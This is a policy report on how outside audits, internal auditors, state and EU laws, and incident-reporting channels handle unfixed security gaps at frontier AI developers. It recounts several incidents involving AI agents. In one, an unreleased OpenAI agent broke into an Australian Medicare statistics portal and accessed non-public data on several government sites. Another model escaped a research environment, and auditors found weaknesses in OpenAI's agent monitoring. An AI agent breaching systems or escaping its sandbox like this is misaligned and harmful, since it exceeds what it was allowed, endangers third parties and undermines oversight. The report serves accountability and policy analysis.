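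Anthropic paused outside parties' hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused training in riskier environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments had to wait for a manual review and others for an improved classifier.

The companies lost research time during these pauses, which makes the pauses more convincing than a promise. But each company decided for itself when its protections were good enough to start again. OpenAI paused for two weeks partly to harden its research environments, but a model still got out of one in September. OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models for another 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

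## What outside auditors can check

An outside auditor could check a developer's judgement that it is safe to resume work after an incident. But an audit shows whether the developer has fixed a known weakness only if the auditor tests the fix, and many audits don't include this.

### Four kinds of outside check

The invented developer from earlier, whose nightly backup had no limit on outgoing data, might say it has now added one. What outsiders can conclude about the repair depends on the kind of check they do.

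| Kind of check | What the outsiders do | What they could say about the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit | Compare the company's controls with a list of requirements, using documents, interviews and samples of records | The company has a rule on outgoing data and a record of the repair |
| Penetration test | Try to break in, as an attacker would | The limit held or failed, if they tried that connection |
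| Certification | Confirm that the company met a published standard | Usually nothing specific |
| Embedded review | Work inside the company for days or months, with access to code, records and staff | The repair works or doesn't, if their terms cover it and they are still there when it is finished |

To check that it has closed an old gap, the company has to ask penetration testers to repeat the original attack. Otherwise, they may spend their time on other routes, and their failure to get in wouldn't show that the gap is closed.

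Auditors often check only a sample of fixes. If a company has marked 500 findings as fixed and ten of the fixes don't work, an auditor who retests 25 at random has about a 60 percent chance of missing all ten. Retesting every serious finding and sampling only the minor ones is safer.

Certificates can mislead because of what they leave out. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, notes that US agencies can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through government-approved cloud services, but the developers don't have to apply the full set of government controls to the internal systems where they build the models. A customer who sees the approval may wrongly assume it covers those systems too. The study also cites research on the payment-card industry, where some scanning tools missed known flaws and businesses received certificates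 despite serious unresolved weaknesses.

### Two researchers inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to test the system that monitors its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. These restrictions are reasonable because a reviewer with an employee's access is also an insider, and AI companies worry that reviewers could take secrets to a rival.

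OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers had agreed that OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and they could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers can't tell how much is missing.

OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its "production safeguards", but they had not verified the patches when they published the summary on 22 October. The review had begun 93 days earlier and ended 72 days earlier, so if OpenAI is right, each patch took about three months at most. Until someone repeats the attacks, these vulnerabilities still count as known gaps. OpenAI's wording also leaves open whether there were others outside its production safeguards.

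A retest would probably take much less than the original three weeks, because the researchers already know which attacks worked. They might have to adapt some of them, since they assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July and OpenAI was expanding it during their visit. The simplest way to improve such an agreement would be to add a return visit and permission to publish how many fixes held.

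### How the terms changed by November

METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the public post. By November, OpenAI was offering outside researchers better publication terms. On 16 November it announced longer assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study or test AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on cooling-off periods, resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

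Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The blogger thezvi quotes the pilot's publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms clearly improve on the summer's, because readers will at least know where the evidence is incomplete.

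The critics object mainly to limits on access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that outside evaluators would have the same kind of access as an employee. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn, wrote that none of the colleagues he asked had a good answer for why the company was still negotiating small improvements in access after Altman's promise.

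The bigger limitation for learning about old security gaps is that the assessments mostly examine whether models work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors would detect it. thezvi points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All four could therefore go well without anyone learning whether OpenAI has cut standing access to its model weights. METR's planned second assessment is the most likely to help, because it would cover OpenAI's monitoring more broadly and could retest the summer's findings, but OpenAI and METR had not yet agreed on its scope.

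### Inspections and penalties in other industries

AI developers negotiate these terms because no law yet obliges them to let auditors in. Mitch and colleagues looked at industries where companies have less choice. They count seven US regimes, but their overview lists eight:

| Regime | How it checks | Deadlines and exceptions | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | Government reviews each site's security plan | Repair plans with timelines; other measures allowed if they achieve the same result | The regulator lost its enforcement powers in 2023 |
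| Electricity grid | Checks against standards that the industry drafts and the government approves | Compliance was voluntary until a 2005 law | Fines and other penalties since that law |
| Nuclear power | Inspections, concentrated on operators with repeated or serious events | None reported | Fines; suspension or loss of licence |
| Contractors with classified information | Detailed reports on security procedures | Companies can avoid the rules by giving up classified work | Loss of clearance; prison for people who deliberately mishandle secrets |
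| Defence contractors' computer systems | Self-certification at first; outside assessment for many now | None reported | Loss of eligibility for contracts |
| Cloud services for government (FedRAMP) | Automated scans and continuous monitoring | Repair plans with timelines; stricter rules for riskier systems | Suspension or loss of authorisation |
| Health records (HIPAA) | Random audits; investigations after breaches and complaints | Repair plans with timelines | Fines; prison in the worst cases |
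| Payment cards | Automated scans and prescribed tests | Alternatives allowed if they meet the same objective | The industry enforces its own rules |

The study's most useful lesson for AI is that self-assessment doesn't work well. The health department at first largely let health-care providers assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread violations and many organisations without basic protections. The Defense Department had also let contractors vouch for their own compliance, and in 2019 auditors found that contractors had not consistently put required controls in place, including multifactor authentication. These organisations had weaker security teams than OpenAI or Anthropic, but the AI companies have more to lose by admitting a failure.

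There also need to be enough inspectors. The health regulator lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had 60 investigators for more than a million organisations. FedRAMP became so slow at approving cloud services that some agencies used unapproved ones. An AI regulator would have only a handful of companies to inspect, but would have to compete with them for specialists.

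Most of the regimes punish companies only for serious, repeated or wilful violations, and usually give them time to fix the problem first. This approach seems right for a company that reports its own gaps, because heavy fines for every open finding would encourage it to stop looking for them. Mitch and colleagues could not say which regime produces the best security, because too little data is public.

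### What the RAND study proposes for AI

Mitch and colleagues set out four options without recommending one. Congress could impose security standards on developers of high-risk models, or agencies could buy AI only from developers that meet such standards. The industry could certify its own members. Or the government could leave developers to regulate themselves and help them with intelligence, staff vetting and security testing. Standards imposed by Congress would give the strongest security but place the greatest burden on developers.

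The study describes the first option in most detail, as a hypothetical regime called SAFE-AI. Inspectors would visit sites, interview staff and compare the company's security plan with what it actually does. Government hackers would test the largest developers' defences. A company with deficiencies would get a corrective action plan, which might allow 30 days to fix critical security failures and 90 days for moderate ones. The company would discuss its progress with the regulator every month, and the regulator could extend a deadline if justified.

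OpenAI's response to Hacktron would have met either deadline easily, but Anthropic's long effort to reduce standing access would have missed both. A regulator would probably have to grant extensions for gaps that can't be fixed without new hardware or a rebuilt data centre, but it would have a dated record of each deferral and the reason for it.

In the study's example, fines for critical violations start at $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million for each day the problem continues. Total fines might be capped at 2 percent of annual revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the cap would be $1 billion, which the fines would reach after 198 days. Further delay would not increase the fines, so the regulator's power to halt training would matter more.

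SAFE-AI would publish an annual report on common gaps without naming the companies. It could name a company that failed to comply, but a company fixing its gaps on schedule could expect some privacy.

### A public record of unfinished repairs

The US government already publishes a similar record for its own agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists its recommendations online and shows whether each is still open. It can close a recommendation as implemented or as not implemented, so an agency that abandons a fix doesn't get credit for making it. In June 2024, the GAO reported that it had made about 1,600 public cybersecurity recommendations since 2010 and that more than 560 of them, about a third, had not yet been implemented.

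Individual GAO audits can also show how long a problem has lasted. In a 2020 audit that Mitch and colleagues cite, the GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade.

These totals measure risk only roughly, because rewriting a manual counts the same as replacing an outdated network. But they let Congress ask why a particular recommendation is still open after five years. Nobody can ask an AI developer the equivalent question, because no frontier developer publishes a comparable list, even a redacted one.

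### Auditors on the company's own staff

Outside reviewers often leave before the repairs are finished. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose that developers also have permanent auditors who are independent of the teams they check, as banks and listed companies commonly do. A chief audit executive would lead the auditors and propose an audit plan for the board to approve. This executive would report directly to the board, so a security chief who had granted a risky waiver could not keep it from the directors.

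The auditors could all be employees, all come from an outside firm, or be a mixture. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture led by an employee, because the company can then limit its most sensitive information to a few people while outside specialists add expertise and credibility. Audits of the company's systems would cover the protection of model weights. Audits of the models can't replace them, because testing how a model answers questions doesn't stop anyone from stealing it.

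The proposal allows for annual, half-yearly, quarterly or continuous audits, and for quick reviews prompted by specific events. It cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a developer with annual audits could release three models between audits. It would make sense to check access to the weights quarterly and to check matters that change more slowly, such as the board's oversight, annually.

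The Institute of Internal Auditors' global standards require internal auditors to confirm that managers have made the agreed fixes. If a fix is late, the auditors must get an explanation, and the chief audit executive decides whether the managers have in effect accepted more risk than the company allows. At an AI developer, this would stop a postponement from becoming permanent unnoticed, and the team that wrote a patch could no longer close the finding on its own.

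The main weakness of internal audit is that the company still pays the auditors. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that independence may be hard to preserve at fast-moving companies led by their founders, where the board may be reluctant to overrule the chief executive. The board also has no general duty to publish what it learns, so although internal auditors are well placed to get old gaps fixed, they can't do much to reassure the public.

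### What the law requires

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. Advocates had wanted a similar requirement in the earlier California and New York laws, but neither final law included it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

From 1 January 2028, Illinois's AI safety law requires developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains each deviation and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency-management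 agency and attorney general. Failing to have the audit can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

The auditor cannot have any financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year.

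The audit covers the security of model weights, but the developer decides much of what the auditor checks. The law requires each developer to publish and follow a framework that covers how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering. If the framework excludes threats from employees who already have access to the weights, as Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did from May 2025, the auditor could find that the company had complied even though those employees could still steal a model. The audit may even encourage companies to narrow their promises, because narrower promises are easier to keep. The law does require companies to publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days.

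Unresolved findings will become public only in part. The published report has to cover deviations from the law, but the company can redact details, and the law also exempts some information from freedom-of-information requests, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Levi and colleagues don't mention any duty for the auditor to report whether the company has fixed last year's deviations. From 2029, readers could check this by comparing two annual reports, if the redactions still let them match findings across the two.

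Two California bills introduced in 2025 took other approaches. SB 813 would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if they were certified by a private body approved by the state's attorney general. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. A register might keep out incompetent or dishonest auditors, but it doesn't oblige any developer to hire an auditor.

The White House accord of September 2026 covers more, but it is weaker because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its November assessments support its promise under the accord to have outsiders assess its "safety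 controls".

| Measure | Does it require outside checks? | Is the security of weights in scope? | Do unresolved findings become public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Yes, as the developer's own framework defines it | In part, with redactions |
| California SB 813, as introduced | No; certification is optional | Depends on the certifying body's rules | Depends on what that body reports |
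| California AB 1405, as introduced | No | No | No; the register covers auditors, not findings |
| White House accord | Promised, but not enforceable | Unclear; OpenAI refers only to "safety controls" | No known duty to publish |

### What a company could safely publish

The published details of an audit would help attackers as much as any other list of unfixed weaknesses, and an AI agent could try every item within hours. OpenAI would have been unwise to publish all 61 pages of a report on how to get around its monitors before fixing the monitors. Staff are also more likely to show auditors problems if the details won't appear in the press.

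A developer can publish the number and age of its audit findings without revealing which system an attacker should try. Suppose a developer reported that, of 40 serious findings, the auditor had retested and closed 31, six were still open, and managers had granted waivers for three. The oldest open finding was 290 days old, and its deadline had moved twice. Customers and legislators could see from this that the company was slow and ask why.

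Publishing such figures might help attackers a little, because a serious weakness that has gone unfixed for 290 days may well stay unfixed for another month. The company could publish the figures three months late, or give ranges instead of exact ages. If a figure would identify the weakness, the auditor could leave it out and state publicly that one item is missing.

Counts of open findings can make honest companies look bad. A developer that hires excellent testers will have more open findings than one that barely tests, and a company can reduce its total by combining ten findings into one. The auditor should therefore count the findings, using the same definitions each year, and report how much testing was done. The share of last year's serious findings that passed a retest is a fairer measure than the total, because a company can't improve it by testing less this year.

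## How information is divided among companies and government agencies

A developer that won't publish how long its known security weaknesses have gone unfixed could still give a government agency a confidential list of them with their ages. No agency is publicly known to receive such a list. Agencies mostly get information after an incident, and often only what the company chooses to send.

This slows repairs, because the organisation that knows about a weakness may not be the one that can fix it.

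### Who holds which piece

The developer has most of the evidence in its logs, its agents' transcripts, its task tracker and any list of exceptions. Its cloud provider can see unusual traffic leaving the machines it rents out, but usually can't tell whether the developer intended it. A test contractor knows how it configured a sandbox. The victim of an attack sees only the attacker's side of the connection. In July 2026, Hugging Face had evidence of a break-in and OpenAI had the agents' messages, and neither company could have explained the attack alone.

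Contracts determine what these private parties must tell each other, and outsiders rarely see the contracts. Government bodies depend on their legal powers:

| Body | What it can demand | What it gets only voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Records, with a warrant or grand-jury subpoena, when it investigates a crime | Early word of a break-in |
| National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence | No regular reports on a developer's weaknesses | Traces of an attack, to compare with what it knows about foreign hackers |
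| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Reports of serious attacks on critical infrastructure, once its rule under a 2022 law applies | Most other warnings, including software flaws |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government | Nothing | Access to models; news of worrying capabilities |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Much the same as CAISI |
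| EU AI Office | Documents, access to models and reports of serious incidents | Details beyond those duties |
| State authorities in California and, from 2027, New York | Reports of the incidents that state law defines | Everything else |

The two institutes that specialise in testing frontier models cannot compel companies to give them anything. The FBI has broad powers to demand information, but it must first learn that an incident has occurred. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the 2023 intrusion, and no general US law requires companies to report the theft of their own secrets.

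CISA may eventually fill part of this gap. Its 2024 draft rule covered most large companies in critical sectors, including information technology, so it would probably apply to the biggest AI developers. They would have 72 hours to report a substantial attack.

Investors have a stronger right to information than most of these agencies do. US-listed companies must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning it would matter to a reasonable investor. The rule already covers Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and would cover any other developer that lists its shares in the US. But a company may reasonably decide that a weakness nobody has exploited doesn't count as an incident under the rule.

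### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an unreleased model to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the Australian state of Victoria, according to Infobae's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026). The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics institute. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, read internal program files and created a small test file.

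The break-in took place on 18 June US time, which was early on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November.

| Australian date | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
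| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff read the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and take the portal offline | 88 |
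| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator find out | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the incident | 97 |

OpenAI knew about the flaw for at least 34 days before the portal went offline. Services Australia, which could have fixed it, didn't know about it for the first 29. During that time, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke later said that AI had cut the time between the detection and exploitation of a flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The ten-hour figure can't apply to every flaw, but 29 days would be a long wait even if the typical time were much longer.

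OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. He now thought it better to give notice even with partial information. According to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, he also said that OpenAI had treated the incident as a technical matter and should have contacted officials directly.

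His explanation accounts for some delay, because OpenAI found the incident while searching billions of test and training runs, and a false alarm would have wasted Services Australia's time. But the agency needed only the portal's address and the method of attack to start checking, and it confirmed the flaw within four days of reading the email. OpenAI could have sent those two facts in August and the rest later.

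The choice of inbox also has an innocent explanation, since outside researchers often report flaws to such an address. In this case, however, OpenAI's own agent had already broken in. The inquiry's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", and the government called the disclosure "inadequate". HeadTopics reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's Sam Altman about a week before the formal notice. Nothing public shows whether Altman knew about the breach when they met.

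Australian authorities also had reasons to control information about the breach. Albanese wanted to know why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At the hearing, Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, and nobody there told the AI Safety Institute until a minister's adviser asked about it. The adviser pointed out that people would ask when the institute had been told. Services Australia's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent.

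Early accounts were incomplete. When the government announced the breach, Marles said the agent's contact with three other government sites appeared to be "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government sites, some of it non-public. Sources still disagree about whether the agent accessed credentials, which matters because stolen credentials might still work after the original flaw is closed. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence of such access, while Infobae reports that the agent consulted credentials.

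The Australian Federal Police did not investigate the break-in because nobody had formally reported a crime, even though a security team, two intelligence and cyber bodies and several ministers knew about it.

OpenAI has since introduced a policy of notifying affected parties immediately, and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By the hearing, it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. Dave Orr, a head of safeguards at Anthropic, told the same inquiry that his company had looked for similar cases on Australian government systems and found none. He said it would report such a case "within a matter of days, or sooner". That period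 begins only when Anthropic detects the incident, and detection took about seven months in its slowest case.

### When a developer must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
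- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last item excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. It is the only one that doesn't require harm.

Under the first item, a company therefore would not have to report the theft of its best model's weights as long as nobody is hurt. If the thief took customers' Social Security numbers instead, state breach laws would require the company to notify those customers. The harm from stolen weights may come months later, when a report can no longer help anyone catch the thief or warn other developers. The legislature may have wanted to avoid sending reports of minor security incidents to an emergency office.

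New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered theft of model weights if it provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. The state later amended the act to follow California's law much more closely. The final definition appears to leave out thefts that injure nobody, although New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's.

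Companies that sign the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, expressly including the theft of weights and a model copying its own weights elsewhere. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The AI Act itself requires every provider of the most capable models on the EU market to report serious incidents, but it defines these by their consequences, such as deaths or damage to infrastructure. Signatories therefore have a much clearer duty to report a theft that causes no such harm.

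| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious security breach |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
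| Theft of weights that injures nobody | No specific duty | Apparently no specific duty | Yes, if the breach is serious |
| Near misses | No | No | Only as background to an incident |
| Known gaps that nobody has exploited | No | No | No separate duty |

Under the EU code, a company has to update the AI Office at least every four weeks while a serious incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These reports include the cause and what the company has done about it, so the AI Office could follow how a company fixes a gap that led to a serious incident. It wouldn't hear about the same gap at a company where it hadn't led to one.

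The Medicare incident shows that a short reporting deadline doesn't help if the rule doesn't cover the incident. If each deadline had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under New York's rule, 17 August under the EU's five-day rule and 27 August under California's. It wrote to Services Australia on 10 September. But New York's law was not yet in force, and the incident doesn't fit California's list of reportable incidents, because nobody was injured and nothing public suggests that the model deceived OpenAI. The EU code covers cyberattacks by models, but it is doubtful that it applies to an unreleased model's attack on a portal in Australia.

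Regulators may learn more about open gaps from regular reports than from incident reports. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that all three frameworks require developers to report on the risks of using models inside the company, including their safeguards and any remaining risks. California requires a summary of these assessments every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. Companies use new models internally well before the public sees them. Anthropic, for example, had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it.

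Maheshwari and colleagues suggest sending indicators of insider threats to regulators confidentially instead of publishing them. These reports could usefully include the number of people with standing access to the weights, or the age of the oldest exception. Their guide is only a recommendation, though, and a company could describe its remaining risks in general terms without listing any unfinished fixes.

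### What rivals tell each other

Developers can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, says in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), his written testimony to a House subcommittee, that all six have joined a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities that are "unique to the most advanced models and agents".

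That wording would fit a new way of getting past a model's safeguards, or an agent that keeps finding weaknesses in sandboxes. It fits an unpatched forum or a badly configured login system less well, because any company can have those. The agreement also leaves out non-member developers, including xAI, so a warning about a shared test contractor might never reach them.

Meserole wants the US government to clarify three legal questions, which give some idea of what makes companies cautious:

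- *Antitrust.* Competitors who discuss security may also reveal their release dates or costs, and regulators could suspect them of coordinating.
- *Export controls.* Under US rules, giving controlled technical information to a foreign employee at another company can count as an export, even if both people are in California.
- *Public disclosure.* A company that volunteers details to an agency may worry that a journalist or rival could obtain them through a freedom-of-information request.

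A 2015 federal law gives companies some protection when they share technical signs of an attack. Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025, which probably made company lawyers more cautious about sharing. The law was written long before AI agents existed, so it may not cover a description of how a model behaved when it escaped.

Commercial worries probably discourage sharing just as much. A developer that discloses a weakness to an information-sharing group gives its rivals a selling point against it, and perhaps a way to attack its systems. The other members might also learn how its model works. The developer will receive the group's warnings even if it shares little, unless the other members require it to contribute.

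Because the channel is private, outsiders can't tell how many warnings it carries or whether anyone acts on them. The July incident reflects poorly on the channel, since Anthropic began searching its own tests only after OpenAI's public announcement. But OpenAI could hardly have sent a private warning much sooner, because it had only just learned of its agents' role, and the channel can't prevent delays within a company.

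### Inquiries into the same companies

Several authorities questioned the same few developers in 2026. The Federal Trade Commission, which deals with unfair business practices, began an industry-wide inquiry. Members of Congress wrote to companies about particular incidents, the EU asked for information, and Australia held a government review and parliamentary hearings.

Government bodies have very different powers to obtain information from companies. The FTC can compel a company to hand over documents, and a congressional committee can issue a subpoena. A single member of Congress can only ask, which is why Anthropic could leave some of Representative Casar's questions unanswered. The Australian inquiry wanted to hear from Altman, but he declined to appear and sent Kwon.

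None of these authorities has publicly said that it is pooling findings with the others. US law lets the FTC share confidential material with other law-enforcement agencies if they agree to protect it, and California may pass incident reports to the federal government, but neither is required to. EU officials are also bound by confidentiality rules. A company can therefore give each authority a narrow answer, and the authorities cannot easily compare the answers.

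The *Terms of Reference* for Australia's own review, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, covered how agencies should share information and what AI companies should have to tell them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government published 18 recommendations on 10 November but not the findings. The detailed timeline came out two weeks later because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for the emails. Separate inquiries duplicate work, but in this case a second inquiry gave the public information that the official review had kept back.

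### One recipient or several

A single recipient for incident reports would have helped in the Medicare case. OpenAI would have known whom to call, and the recipient could have alerted Services Australia, the intelligence agency and the AI Safety Institute on the same day. The recipient could also notice patterns across reports. If three developers each report one odd connection from the same contractor's sandbox, each connection may look like a small mistake, but someone with all three reports would check the contractor.

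The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a shared centre for AI security threats, led by the Department of Homeland Security. It would follow the model of the information-sharing centres that banks, hospitals and other industries already have. Meserole is sceptical of new bodies. He argues that building on trusted relationships is faster, and that existing channels should be adapted to handle information about frontier models. He also warns that too many technical reports could obscure the important ones.

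He is probably right about speed, at least for companies already in the Forum. But his organisation is one of those existing channels, and its members decide what to share through it. Improving it would not have helped Services Australia either, which doesn't belong to any organisation that OpenAI reports to.

Australia is moving towards compulsory reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published recommendations ask officials to consider requiring companies to report rogue models, and set no start date. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported instead that companies would have to report them immediately. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a new regulator that can impose penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary inquiry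 that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

One of the recommendations goes further than the American laws by including near misses. It would protect companies that report them, with rules like Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict how the government can use information that companies volunteer after a cyberattack. American aviation has a similar arrangement. Pilots send reports of near misses to NASA, which is a good recipient because it can't punish anyone. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

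The protection should depend on prompt reporting. Otherwise, a developer could wait three months, report just before a journalist publishes the story and still escape a penalty. The protection also can't excuse a company that finds a flaw in someone else's server from telling the server's owner, whatever the company tells a confidential centre.

The greatest danger of a single centre is that it would hold information about every developer's weaknesses in one place. In January 2024, hackers got into CISA's online system for chemical plants, which held the plants' security plans and assessments of their vulnerabilities. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken any data, but it had to warn the plants that they might have. The most capable states would be at least as interested in a database of unfixed weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and one break-in could expose the weaknesses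 of all three. The centre's staff would also have inside knowledge of every company.

A centre could avoid much of this by collecting less. For an incident, it needs to know who is affected, what kind of system failed, when the company found out and whether the route is closed. For a gap that nobody has exploited, it would need only an identification number, a severity rating and a due date. The developer could keep the technical details on its own systems and show them to an inspector on request. The centre would still learn that a serious gap had been open for a year, but anyone who stole its files would not learn how to exploit the gap.

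Some reports must include more technical detail because other companies may need it to protect themselves. The centre could send those details directly to the organisations at risk and delete them once those organisations confirm the repair. This would take more staff than running a shared inbox, including someone to read email overnight.
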